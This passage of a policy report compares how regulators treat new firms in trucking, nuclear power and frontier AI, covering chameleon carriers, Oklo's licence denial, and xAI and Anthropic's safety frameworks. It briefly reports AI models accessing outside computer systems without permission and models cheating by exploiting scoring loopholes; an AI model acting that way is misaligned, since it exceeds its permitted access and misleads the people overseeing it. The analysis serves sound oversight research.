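To test whether audits reduce crashes, FMCSA could choose by lottery which companies in its backlog to audit first, then compare their crashes with those of the companies still waiting. Comparing audited companies with those it happened to miss would be less reliable, because the missed companies may differ in other ways.

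### Companies that come back under new names

A "chameleon" carrier registers as a new company to escape its old record. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. FMCSA had ordered the operator out of service two months earlier, and investigators found that it was a chameleon. At the time, a banned company could apply again with the same name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no process for detecting it.

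In 2009 GAO identified 20 bus companies that were probably reincarnations of ones FMCSA had shut down. Some had made little effort to hide the connection. One in California operated from a shop with the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began vetting every for-hire bus company that applied for operating authority, and in 2009 it added household movers. Staff compared each application with the records of poorly performing carriers, searched public records and asked local officials what they knew. By May 2011, FMCSA had rejected 1,408 of 5,777 applicants, some only for not answering questions. Another 527 movers applied instead as freight carriers, which FMCSA did not vet, and officials suspected that some did so to avoid the check.

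### GAO's 2012 test

Buses and movers made up only 2 percent of new applicants. GAO wanted to know whether FMCSA could use its existing data to pick out suspicious applicants among the rest. It compared companies that applied between 2005 and 2010 with every carrier registered since 1974, and gave each pair a score:

*score = (company name × officer's name) + 2(Social Security number) + 2(employer tax number) + 2(Dun & Bradstreet number) + phone + 0.5(address)*

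Each item counts as 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. (A Dun & Bradstreet number identifies a business location.) Because the two name scores are multiplied, a shared company name adds nothing unless an officer's name matches too. This avoids flagging unrelated firms that happen to share a name.

GAO counted an applicant as suspect if its score passed a threshold and the older company had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine, an out-of-service order or a bankruptcy. GAO described one applicant that shared a company name, officer and phone number with a carrier that had crashed and been shut down. Its score would be 2, and GAO counted it as suspect. Another applicant matched an older company on six items, for a score of 6.5, but GAO did not count it as suspect because the older company had no such motive.

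The results cover the time from each company's registration to the end of 2010. A severe crash is one that killed or injured someone.

| | Suspect applicants | Other new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 5,640 | 320,597 |
| Had a severe crash | 996 (18%) | 18,838 (6%) |
| Received a fine | 349 (6%) | 7,257 (2%) |
| Ordered out of service | 415 (7%) | 33,760 (11%) |

GAO did not prove that any of the 5,640 companies was a chameleon, and owners may start a new firm for ordinary reasons, such as a divorce or a move. But older companies with a motive to become chameleons were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one, a difference that coincidence and ordinary reasons would not explain.

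The threefold difference in crashes probably overstates how much worse the suspects drove. GAO counted companies that had crashed rather than crashes per mile, and it included companies that never operated. A reopened firm may have trucks, drivers and customers from its first day, while many genuine newcomers hardly drive at all. The motive test also tends to select older companies that had been busy enough to have a crash or be fined. The comparison still helps inspectors decide whom to investigate, because they need to know which companies will crash, whatever the reason.

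FMCSA ordered fewer of the suspect companies out of service, even though more of them crashed. Experienced evaders may know how to satisfy an auditor, but GAO's figures don't show whether that is the reason. The figures do suggest that ordinary enforcement was poor at identifying these companies.

Suspected chameleons also made up only 5 percent of the new carriers that had severe crashes. Removing every suspect would have lowered the share of new applicants with a severe crash from 6.1 to 5.9 percent. Unless GAO's method missed a great many chameleons, they do not explain why new carriers as a group might be more dangerous.

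### Closing the loophole

In 2012, proving that two companies were really one was slow and depended on state law. In Texas, a company that took over another's business was not responsible for that business's liabilities unless it clearly accepted them. In Florida, the same people had to be involved in both firms, so an owner could get around the requirement by naming a spouse as the new company's officer. A first fine for evading regulations was $200 to $500, which could be less than the application fee. GAO warned that much higher fines might give more companies a reason to disappear.

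Congress and FMCSA tightened the rules that year. The law now forbids using common ownership, management, control or family relationships to hide a history of violations, and FMCSA can combine the records of linked companies. In February 2016 the agency extended its vetting to all new applicants, including freight companies, using a method based on GAO's. But according to Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers*, enforcement of the ban on reincarnated companies has been "essentially nonexistent".

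The problem has clearly persisted. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* describes 32 companies that together reported 38 trucks. Inspection records linked them to 6,082 different vehicles, including one pickup that had appeared under seven companies' registration numbers. Most of the companies were no more than a few years old. An owner who expects to fail an audit can let the old number lapse and register again, which starts a new 18-month monitoring period. Legitimate leasing could explain some of the shared vehicles, but it is very unlikely to explain a total about 160 times what the companies reported.

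In May 2026 the government launched a new registration system, Motus, which requires official identification and a facial scan. The old system required little more than an email, a name and a physical address, according to the Department of Transportation, quoted in The Blaze's *Fraudulent trucking carriers just ran out of road with new registration system* (2026). Motus should make it harder to invent an owner, but it will do less to stop a real person, such as a cousin, from registering the company for someone else. FMCSA also said in March that it would introduce a proficiency test for new carriers, which Congress had ordered in 2012.

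Two bills would go further. Senator Todd Young's office (2026) announced the Senate version of the SAFE Act in July, after a House version in February. The bill would require a study of chameleon carriers and an automated tool to detect them at registration. Two years after the tool came into use, the department's inspector general would check the tool's errors and whether severe crashes had fallen, according to FreightWaves' *New Senate bill targets ‘chameleon carriers’ that reopen to escape penalties*. The REVOKE Act, from September, would let the Transportation Secretary immediately inactivate certain USDOT numbers (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). Faster shutdowns would help only if officials could also stop the same people from registering again.

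### Tracking people as well as companies

If a monitoring period depends on a company's legal age, a beginner could avoid it by buying an older company, and an offender can hide past violations by using a new company. Regulators therefore need to know who owns and manages the business, and for trucking it also helps to know which vehicles it uses.

Each of these clues can mislead. Honest companies buy used trucks, and Florida officers told GAO that company officers often have legitimate ties to other carriers, so it is better to treat a match as a reason to ask questions than as proof. The best time to ask is before registration, when the applicant has to answer and FMCSA can refuse to register for-hire carriers that do not. Once a company is operating, the agency has to prove its case. Identity checks should therefore come before entry, even if the safety audit comes later.

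The trucking rules use personal histories mainly to catch offenders. A manager with a clean twenty-year record who founds a company still enters the same 18-month programme as a beginner.

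## New nuclear operators and the safety case before operation

Unlike a new trucking company, a nuclear operator must persuade a regulator that its plant is safe before loading any fuel, even if it has run reactors for fifty years. Because every applicant must do this, American law adds few requirements for new firms, mainly that they give more detail about their funding. But meeting the same safety standard can be much harder for a newcomer, as the start-up Oklo found in 2022.

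### One plant from site to operation

Unit 3 of the Vogtle power station in Georgia recently went through the whole American licensing process. Its main owner, Georgia Power, already had two reactors running on the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, could stop the project at several hold points, stages that a company needs the regulator's permission to pass.

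| Stage | What the company submits | What the NRC does | Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siting | Safety and environmental reports on the site, emergency plans | Issues an early site permit | August 2009 |
| Construction | Full safety analysis of the design and site | Issues a combined licence | February 2012 |
| Fuel loading | Proof that the finished plant meets nearly 400 inspection and test criteria | Confirms that the plant meets them | August 2022 |
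| Operation | Results of start-up tests at rising power | Keeps inspecting, and can order a shutdown | Commercial operation from July 2023 |

A combined licence gives a company permission to build and conditional permission to operate, so the company needs a complete design before construction starts. Under an older, two-step route, it starts building based on a preliminary safety analysis and submits a final one when it applies to operate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; general information* (2011) requires even the preliminary analysis to assume a major accident, generally one in which much of the core melts, and to calculate how much radioactive material would leak from the containment building.

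The checks at Vogtle found faults even though the owner was experienced. In 2021, NRC inspectors reported that builders had not kept safety-related cables far enough from other cables. In early 2023, start-up tests revealed a vibrating pipe in the cooling system.

### What the evidence consists of

At full power, the core of Vogtle 3 produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat. Just after operators stop the chain reaction, radioactive decay still produces about 6.5 percent of that, or 220 megawatts. An hour later, it produces about 1.5 percent, or 50 megawatts. The fuel would melt if nothing removed this heat. The plant's safety case therefore includes a claim that gravity and natural circulation can cool the core for 72 hours without outside electricity or any action by the operators.

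Much of the support for this claim comes from known physics. Scientists have measured decay heat for decades, so engineers can calculate how much heat the plant has to remove. Researchers at Oregon State University tested the cooling system on a quarter-height model, and manufacturers test the valves one by one. The world's reactors have also run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which gives designers good data on how often pumps fail and pipes crack.

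Operating history is weaker evidence about rare disasters. The NRC uses a benchmark of one accident with core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, the world has had five in 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. Three of these happened together and all five involved older designs, so the figure is a poor forecast for Vogtle 3. The whole industry took about seventy years to gather even that much evidence, so the safety case for a new design has to rest mostly on physics and tests. An AI lab planning a training run would need substitutes for both.

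Sound physics does not make a safety case reliable if the company starts from a bad assumption. Tokyo Electric Power had run reactors at Fukushima for forty years and had checked its defences against a tsunami of under 6 metres. The tsunami that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

### The British site licence

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses a company to use a particular site and attaches 36 standard conditions. One requires the company to produce safety cases covering every period from design to decommissioning. Others let ONR set hold points during construction and commissioning, so a site licence alone does not allow a company to build and start a reactor.

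American applicants mostly have to show that they meet detailed rules, many of which the NRC wrote for water-cooled reactors. A British operator must argue that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting every safety improvement unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The British approach probably suits an unusual design better, because the applicant needs fewer exemptions. But it is harder for an inexperienced company, which has to work out for itself how to make a good argument.

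The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the company as well as the plant, and one licence condition requires the company to have enough money and staff to run the site safely. In 2022 ONR withheld a licence from Sizewell C, a company formed to build a single power station. The application met almost all of ONR's requirements, but the company had not settled its shareholders' agreement or its ownership of the land. ONR granted the licence in May 2024.

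### What being new adds

American regulations set extra financial requirements for new nuclear companies. Every applicant to build a plant must show that it has the money or can reasonably expect to get it. Section 50.33(f)(4) of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a "newly-formed entity" organised mainly to build or run the plant to describe its legal and financial ties to its owners and show that they can pay what they have promised. The NRC may ask for any other information it needs to judge the firm's finances.

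According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 50*, the reason is that an established firm can usually submit accounts from past operations and a new one cannot. Both submit the same kind of cost estimate. A new firm funded by a parent company must provide the same information about the parent as if the parent were applying. The FDIC likewise considers the parent when it lets a bank's subsidiary open with less capital, but the nuclear rule requires better evidence of funding from new firms and no extra capital.

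This rule does not cover experience of running reactors, so a new company owned by an old utility may satisfy it easily. Utilities that recover their costs through regulated electricity prices need no financial review when they apply for an operating licence. A newer set of reactor rules is looser for other applicants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial qualifications* requires only that they "appear to be financially qualified".

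The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, publishes a guide for countries that have never had a nuclear power plant, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power*, which first appeared in 2007. It lists 19 matters to settle, including laws, a regulator, trained staff, funding and waste. A country should be ready to make an informed commitment to a nuclear programme at the first milestone, to invite bids for a plant at the second, and to commission and operate it at the third. The agency expects this to take 10 to 15 years. It asks for this much preparation because a nuclear programme commits a country for about a century, and because a country that buys a reactor still needs people to run and regulate it.

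The approach is voluntary, and the agency reviews a country's progress only when invited. The United Arab Emirates followed it and finished building its first reactor in 2018, but did not license the operator, Nawah, until February 2020. Nawah needed part of that time to train its staff, even though a Korean company with long experience was a part-owner. An American nuclear start-up can draw on a regulator and a workforce that took decades to develop. In frontier AI, every country is a newcomer because none has a regulator with long experience in licensing models.

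Both new and established operators must carry liability insurance. American law requires the owner of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at any company's plant costs more than that, owners must also contribute up to about $166 million for each large reactor they have, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Smaller reactors need less cover. Insurance on this scale partly solves the problem of operators that can't pay for the damage they cause, and the shared pool gives experienced companies a reason to worry about a careless newcomer.

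### Oklo's first application

Jacob DeWitte and Caroline Cochran founded Oklo in 2013. In March 2020 the company applied for a combined licence for Aurora, a tiny plant in Idaho that would produce 1.5 megawatts of electricity. Aurora was a fast reactor, which does not use water to slow neutrons as ordinary plants do.

According to NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the agency's staff immediately saw large gaps in Oklo's application. They accepted it and split the review in two, although they could have left it on hold until Oklo filled the gaps. Oklo would first resolve four basic issues, which the staff expected to take five months, and the staff would then schedule the full review. Nineteen months later, the first stage was still unfinished.

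Oklo never resolved two of the issues. One was the maximum credible accident, the worst accident the company considers realistic for the design. The other was which equipment counts as safety-related and must therefore meet the strictest standards. Oklo had invented its own method for each and concluded that it needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

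This was not absurd for such a small reactor. Aurora's core would have produced about 4 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat just after shutdown would have been about a quarter of a megawatt, roughly a thousandth of Vogtle 3's. But NRC staff wanted to see how Oklo had reached its conclusion, and the company kept sending material that the staff considered conceptual. Oklo sent two reports on its methods in July 2021 and revised them in October after three public meetings, but the staff found no substantive new information.

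Some of the trouble began before Oklo applied. It had met NRC staff on several topics, but then changed its design and did not incorporate their feedback. It had tried an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyse, but used a different one in its application. Oklo also caused some of the delay, since the NRC paused the technical review at its request in December 2020.

The NRC denied the application in January 2022 but left Oklo free to apply again. Oklo told the trade magazine POWER that the application gave it a foundation for supplying more information. It later redesigned Aurora to produce up to 75 megawatts, fifty times the original output, which weakens its original argument based on small size. In May 2026, Oklo (2026) announced that the NRC had approved the new plant's principal design criteria, its basic safety requirements, in less than half the usual time.

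Meanwhile Oklo had turned to the Department of Energy, which can authorise reactors for research and demonstration. The department approved Aurora's preliminary safety analysis in June (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). Oklo built a separate test reactor, Groves, in Texas, and the department cleared it for fuel loading in July after a readiness review (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026). Groves started its first chain reaction in August, less than a year after groundbreaking, and the department lifted its last hold point in November (World Nuclear News, *US test reactor cleared for operations*, 2026). Oklo now has a working test reactor but still needs NRC approval to run Aurora commercially.

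### Weak applicants or unfamiliar designs?

NRC staff rejected Oklo's safety argument because it was incomplete. They made no finding on Aurora's safety, so the denial is not evidence that the reactor was dangerous. It also leaves open whether Oklo failed to complete the argument because the company was inexperienced or because the design was so unusual.

Two other start-ups suggest that neither being a new company nor using an unfamiliar design is enough to make an application fail. NuScale, founded in 2007, won NRC approval in 2020 for a small reactor that uses ordinary water cooling. Kairos Power, founded in 2016, chose a much less familiar design cooled by molten salt. It received a construction permit for a test reactor in December 2023, a little over two years after applying. Kairos had discussed its methods with the NRC at length beforehand. It also needed a less complete design than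 Oklo, because a construction permit can rest on a preliminary design, while Oklo's combined licence required a finished one.

Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and the record leaves out start-ups that could not afford to apply. The two causes also reinforce each other, because an unfamiliar design requires a company to produce more new evidence, and an inexperienced company is more likely to misjudge how much is enough. Firms that go step by step and listen to reviewers do seem to fare better in the process. These habits are useful in an operator, but they do not guarantee that its reactor will be safe.

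### The cost of proof, and proof on paper

NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application. The NRC also charges fees, because Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* puts the amount to be recovered at about $819.7 million for fiscal 2026. Only $189.4 million of that would come from fees for specific services, such as reviewing an application, and the other 77 percent would come from annual fees. Fees are therefore a smaller barrier to a newcomer than the work of producing evidence and the years without revenue.

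A company can also spend a great deal on a worthless safety case. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to catch the errors.

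Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years. That is a reason not to relax the standard of proof for established firms. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who know the equipment and use the document. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson makes the more basic criticism that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could cause harm. Hold points help with both problems only if the regulator insists on physical tests as well as documents, because a test can reveal a fault, such as a vibrating pipe, that is hard to argue away.

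### Faster American licensing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and rewrite its rules. The agency had usually scheduled 36 months for an application like Oklo's. Many new reactor applications now have 18 months, and a rule published on 3 November 2026 sets strict deadlines for hearings at which opponents can challenge them, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC (2026) also proposed in July to revise its requirements for almost every stage of a plant's life.

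In October, the NRC made the change that matters most to Oklo by agreeing to let applicants for commercial licences use safety evidence from reactors that the energy or defence departments had authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the reactor start-ups Valar Atomics and Deep Fission among the supporters. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the change would weaken independent oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that its safety standards had not changed.

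Test data can give a new company some of the operating history it lacks, so the rule is sensible in principle. But results from Groves will help Aurora only where the two reactors share parts or physics. The Energy Department also promotes the reactors it authorises, the same kind of conflict that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The department was also working to a political target of three new reactors running by 4 July 2026.

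The faster schedule also depends on capable reviewers. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, as FedScoop reported. Oklo's reviewers spent 19 months asking how the company had reached its conclusions. Less experienced staff with an 18-month deadline might refuse an unfamiliar design sooner, or accept an argument they had not fully checked.

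## xAI and Anthropic: two new developers that reached the frontier

Anthropic and xAI needed no permission to train their first models, whereas Oklo needed permission before it could load fuel into a commercial reactor. Former OpenAI staff led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in early 2021. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, set up xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July. Each company reached the frontier within about two years and decided for itself what safety work to do and when to publish it.

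| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Early 2021 | March 2023 |
| First public model | Claude, March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 |
| First model to rival the leaders | Claude, trained by spring 2022 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| First safety framework | September 2023 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 |
| First safety report on a model | July 2023, with the release of Claude 2 | August 2025, six weeks after the release of Grok 4 |

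xAI finished its framework about two years and five months after its founding, slightly sooner than Anthropic, which took more than two and a half years. But Anthropic finished its framework six months after releasing its first public model, while xAI took 21 months. The time since first release matters more for safety, because a lab that has released nothing has exposed fewer people to its mistakes. Anthropic also had no earlier framework to copy, while xAI could read those of several competitors.

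The last row depends on what counts as a full safety report. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 mainly covered bias, honesty and harmful answers. The company first published results of tests against its framework's thresholds for catastrophic risk in March 2024, with Claude 3, a year after it first released a model to the public.

### Four months to build a data centre

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, the two companies built the site in 122 days, and training started 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. Systems of that size usually take many months or years. xAI then began doubling the site from 100,000 chips to 200,000. It brought a second site, Colossus II, into operation in 91 days, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), which draws on a stock-market filing.

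A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips, compared with 116 days on 10,000. An inspector who visited on the first day of construction and returned six months later could have found a finished data centre and a finished frontier model. This is faster than ValuJet's growth, and a monitoring scheme based on yearly visits would be nearly useless at this pace.

### A late framework with softer wording

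In May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft by the deadline, but it applied only to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025), which excluded Grok 3, released the same month. The company promised an updated version within three months and published it after about six.

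xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after that promise had lapsed and before the final framework appeared. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the release came without a safety report. Whether the draft covered Grok 4 depends on whether xAI had begun developing the model by February, which only the company knew.

The xAI (2025) framework of 20 August was in some ways more definite than the draft published in February. xAI's February draft listed benchmarks with placeholders for the thresholds, along with examples such as 30 percent on a test of hacking skill. In August the company set two limits. A model could be released if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI dropped the example limits on hacking skill and on a model's tendency to seek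 power.

xAI also weakened its emergency commitments. In the draft, it wrote that it "would immediately notify" the police or other agencies of an imminent, seriously harmful event. The final text reads "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify". xAI similarly changed a commitment to shut down a dangerous system into an option.

A model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK tests would meet xAI's honesty limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. The criticism seems right, because a model could answer truthfully under pressure and still be capable of breaking out of a test environment. The limit also does not become stricter as models grow more capable. The version of the article on the forum LessWrong adds that xAI did not disclose whether it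 had met its limit on restricted questions.

xAI's account is that ordinary risk management, as used in aerospace, fits AI badly because nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. It calls scenarios of lost control speculative and hard to specify. It also argues that running Grok in public on the social network X lets it notice problems and respond quickly. That can work for offensive posts, which users see and report. It is a poor way to discover that a model can help to make a weapon.

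xAI revised and renamed its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect (xAI 2025). The version of 30 June 2026 uses terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (xAI 2026). The dates suggest that new laws prompted both revisions. If so, legal duties affected xAI's paperwork more than the company's experience did.

### Grok's public failures

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions and promised to publish those instructions and monitor replies around the clock. In July, the day before Grok 4 launched, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had been live for about 16 hours.

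Both episodes fit Stinchcombe's account of young organisations fairly well. In each, somebody changed a widely used product, and no routine check stopped them. Haste may better explain the second episode, though, since a company can install such a check in its first month if it wants one.

The most serious failure came around the turn of the year, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Authorities in several countries opened investigations. Baltimore sued X and xAI in March 2026, and a group of teenagers sued xAI in California, according to Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026). SpaceX warned investors in the prospectus for its share listing that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations (Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)). xAI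 had released a tool with weak limits, which was more a product decision than a failure of coordination.

All three episodes fell in xAI's third year, so a three-year monitoring period like the one for new American banks would have only just covered them. Inspectors in the first year would have found a company with one modest chatbot.

### A new lab inside an old company

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 (SpaceX, *S-1/A*). The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026). xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), and in October Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI (Jalopnik, *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, 2026).

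The purchase made a three-year-old lab part of a company founded in 2002. SpaceX has long experience of engineering under safety regulators, but that experience does not teach its staff how to test a language model. The Russian-language article *SpaceX активно сливается с xAI. Маск намекает на объединение Tesla и SpaceX* (2026) reports that Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in September that some SpaceX staff had moved to xAI to fill gaps in leadership and engineering, and that the integration was not complete. A lab that replaces its leaders three years after its founding may be newer, in Stinchcombe's sense, than its age implies.

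Under revenue tests, the combined company counts as large. SpaceX had $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025, and the unit containing xAI and X brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). California counts affiliates' revenue, so xAI has to write and follow a risk framework regardless of how much Grok earns. A rule based on the parent company's age would have classed xAI as established as soon as SpaceX bought it.

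### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels according to how dangerous they could be, and each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic said it would stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew the protections, and resume once the protections had caught up. The company was giving itself permission to proceed in stages, and nobody outside could enforce the conditions, but employees, customers and journalists could compare its conduct with the policy.

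In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It replaced that commitment with plans for future safety work and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

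The argument is coherent, but Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when stopping has become expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the promise required it to stop. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned similar pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Supervisors should therefore expect a new firm to drop some of its voluntary commitments as it grows, which is an argument for writing those commitments into a licence.

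Anthropic has since pressed for rules that would apply to everyone. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes a recent essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that set out five things AI legislation should include and described steps the company had already taken towards them on its own.

### Does age predict a developer's grade?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest public comparison of developers' safety practices. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts used this evidence to give letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for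 an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

| Developer | Founded | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 2023 | F | 0.65 | No |
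| DeepSeek | 2023 | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | F | 0.33 | No |

The founding years show when each company was founded, except for Google DeepMind, where the year is when DeepMind began as an independent start-up. Meta did not open its AI lab until 2013.

The three developers founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores. If scores were unrelated to age, that would happen about one time in 84. But the next youngest developer, Anthropic, has the highest score. Ranking all nine by age and by score gives a correlation of about 0.5 in favour of older firms, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. Leaving out Anthropic raises the correlation to about 0.7, so a single company has a large effect on the result.

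Other differences between the companies explain the scores in the table just as well as age does. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times. The survey filled gaps in the public evidence, and taking part is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their model weights. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence, so agreeing with the institute can raise a company's score slightly.

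xAI's own history also counts against age as an explanation. Between the Winter 2025 edition and this one it fell from fourth place to seventh, and from a D to an F, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A firm that became safer with experience should have moved the other way. Part of xAI's fall may be due to its failure to return the survey, for the first time since the index began. But the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. They finished gathering evidence before xAI published its June framework, which could improve its next grade.

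Tests of the models themselves do not depend on what developers disclose, and in two such tests the results did not correspond to the age of the company. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in the scoring of a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's model did worse than xAI's, but it is one of Google's smaller models and the test had only 25 scenarios. Two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

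The index therefore gives a regulator some reason to scrutinize a developer in its first three years, but no good reason to assume the worst. Anthropic, for example, was two years old when it wrote the framework that others later imitated.

### The 2026 incidents

During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed outside computer systems without permission. These four companies are among the most established developers, and they hold the top four places in the safety index. The incidents suggest that experience and a large safety team are not enough to keep a frontier model under control. They are a strong argument against exempting established firms from the standards that apply to new ones.

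These incidents do not show that established firms are more dangerous than new ones. The established firms run the most capable models, which can do things that weaker models cannot, and they run them far more often. Suppose one company carries out a million test runs in a year and has four incidents, while a new lab carries out 50,000 and has none. At the first company's rate, the new lab would expect 0.2 incidents, so its clean record would be almost no evidence that it is safer.

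Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison. A developer discovers most such incidents by monitoring its own systems, and outsiders often learn of them only because the developer publishes a report. A lab with no safety team could have the same incidents and never notice. To compute a rate, a regulator would need every developer to report incidents under one definition, along with the number of hours its models ran with access to tools. GAO could compare new airlines with old ones because the FAA counted departures, but no AI regulator collects an equivalent figure.

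### Why more teams can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of the worry that each new developer tempts the others to test less. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the first to finish wins everything. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

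The remaining factor, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing to a competitor that builds a safe AI. At 0, a team is equally happy whoever wins. At 1, it considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that each team knows its own skill but not the others', and that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of the *n* teams then does best by choosing

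*safety = skill / (1 + e(n − 1))*

as long as the others do the same. With more competitors or more enmity, a team gives up more safety to improve its chance of winning. The most skilled team wins, and its skill averages *n/(n + 1)*, which gives the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 38% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
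| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Every extra team adds danger when enmity is high, but extra teams reduce it when enmity is zero, because the best of five teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two and so has more room for caution. A third team lowers the risk when enmity is below one-seventh.

Extra teams also do no harm if skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In a version of the model where teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', and skill ranges from 0 to 4, up to four teams would all choose complete safety even if they were bitter enemies. Adding a fifth would create a 20 percent chance of disaster.

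The researchers also found that teams are safest when none of them knows who is ahead. If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead, and each additional team tends to shrink that lead. In frontier AI, public leaderboards show roughly who is ahead within days of each release.

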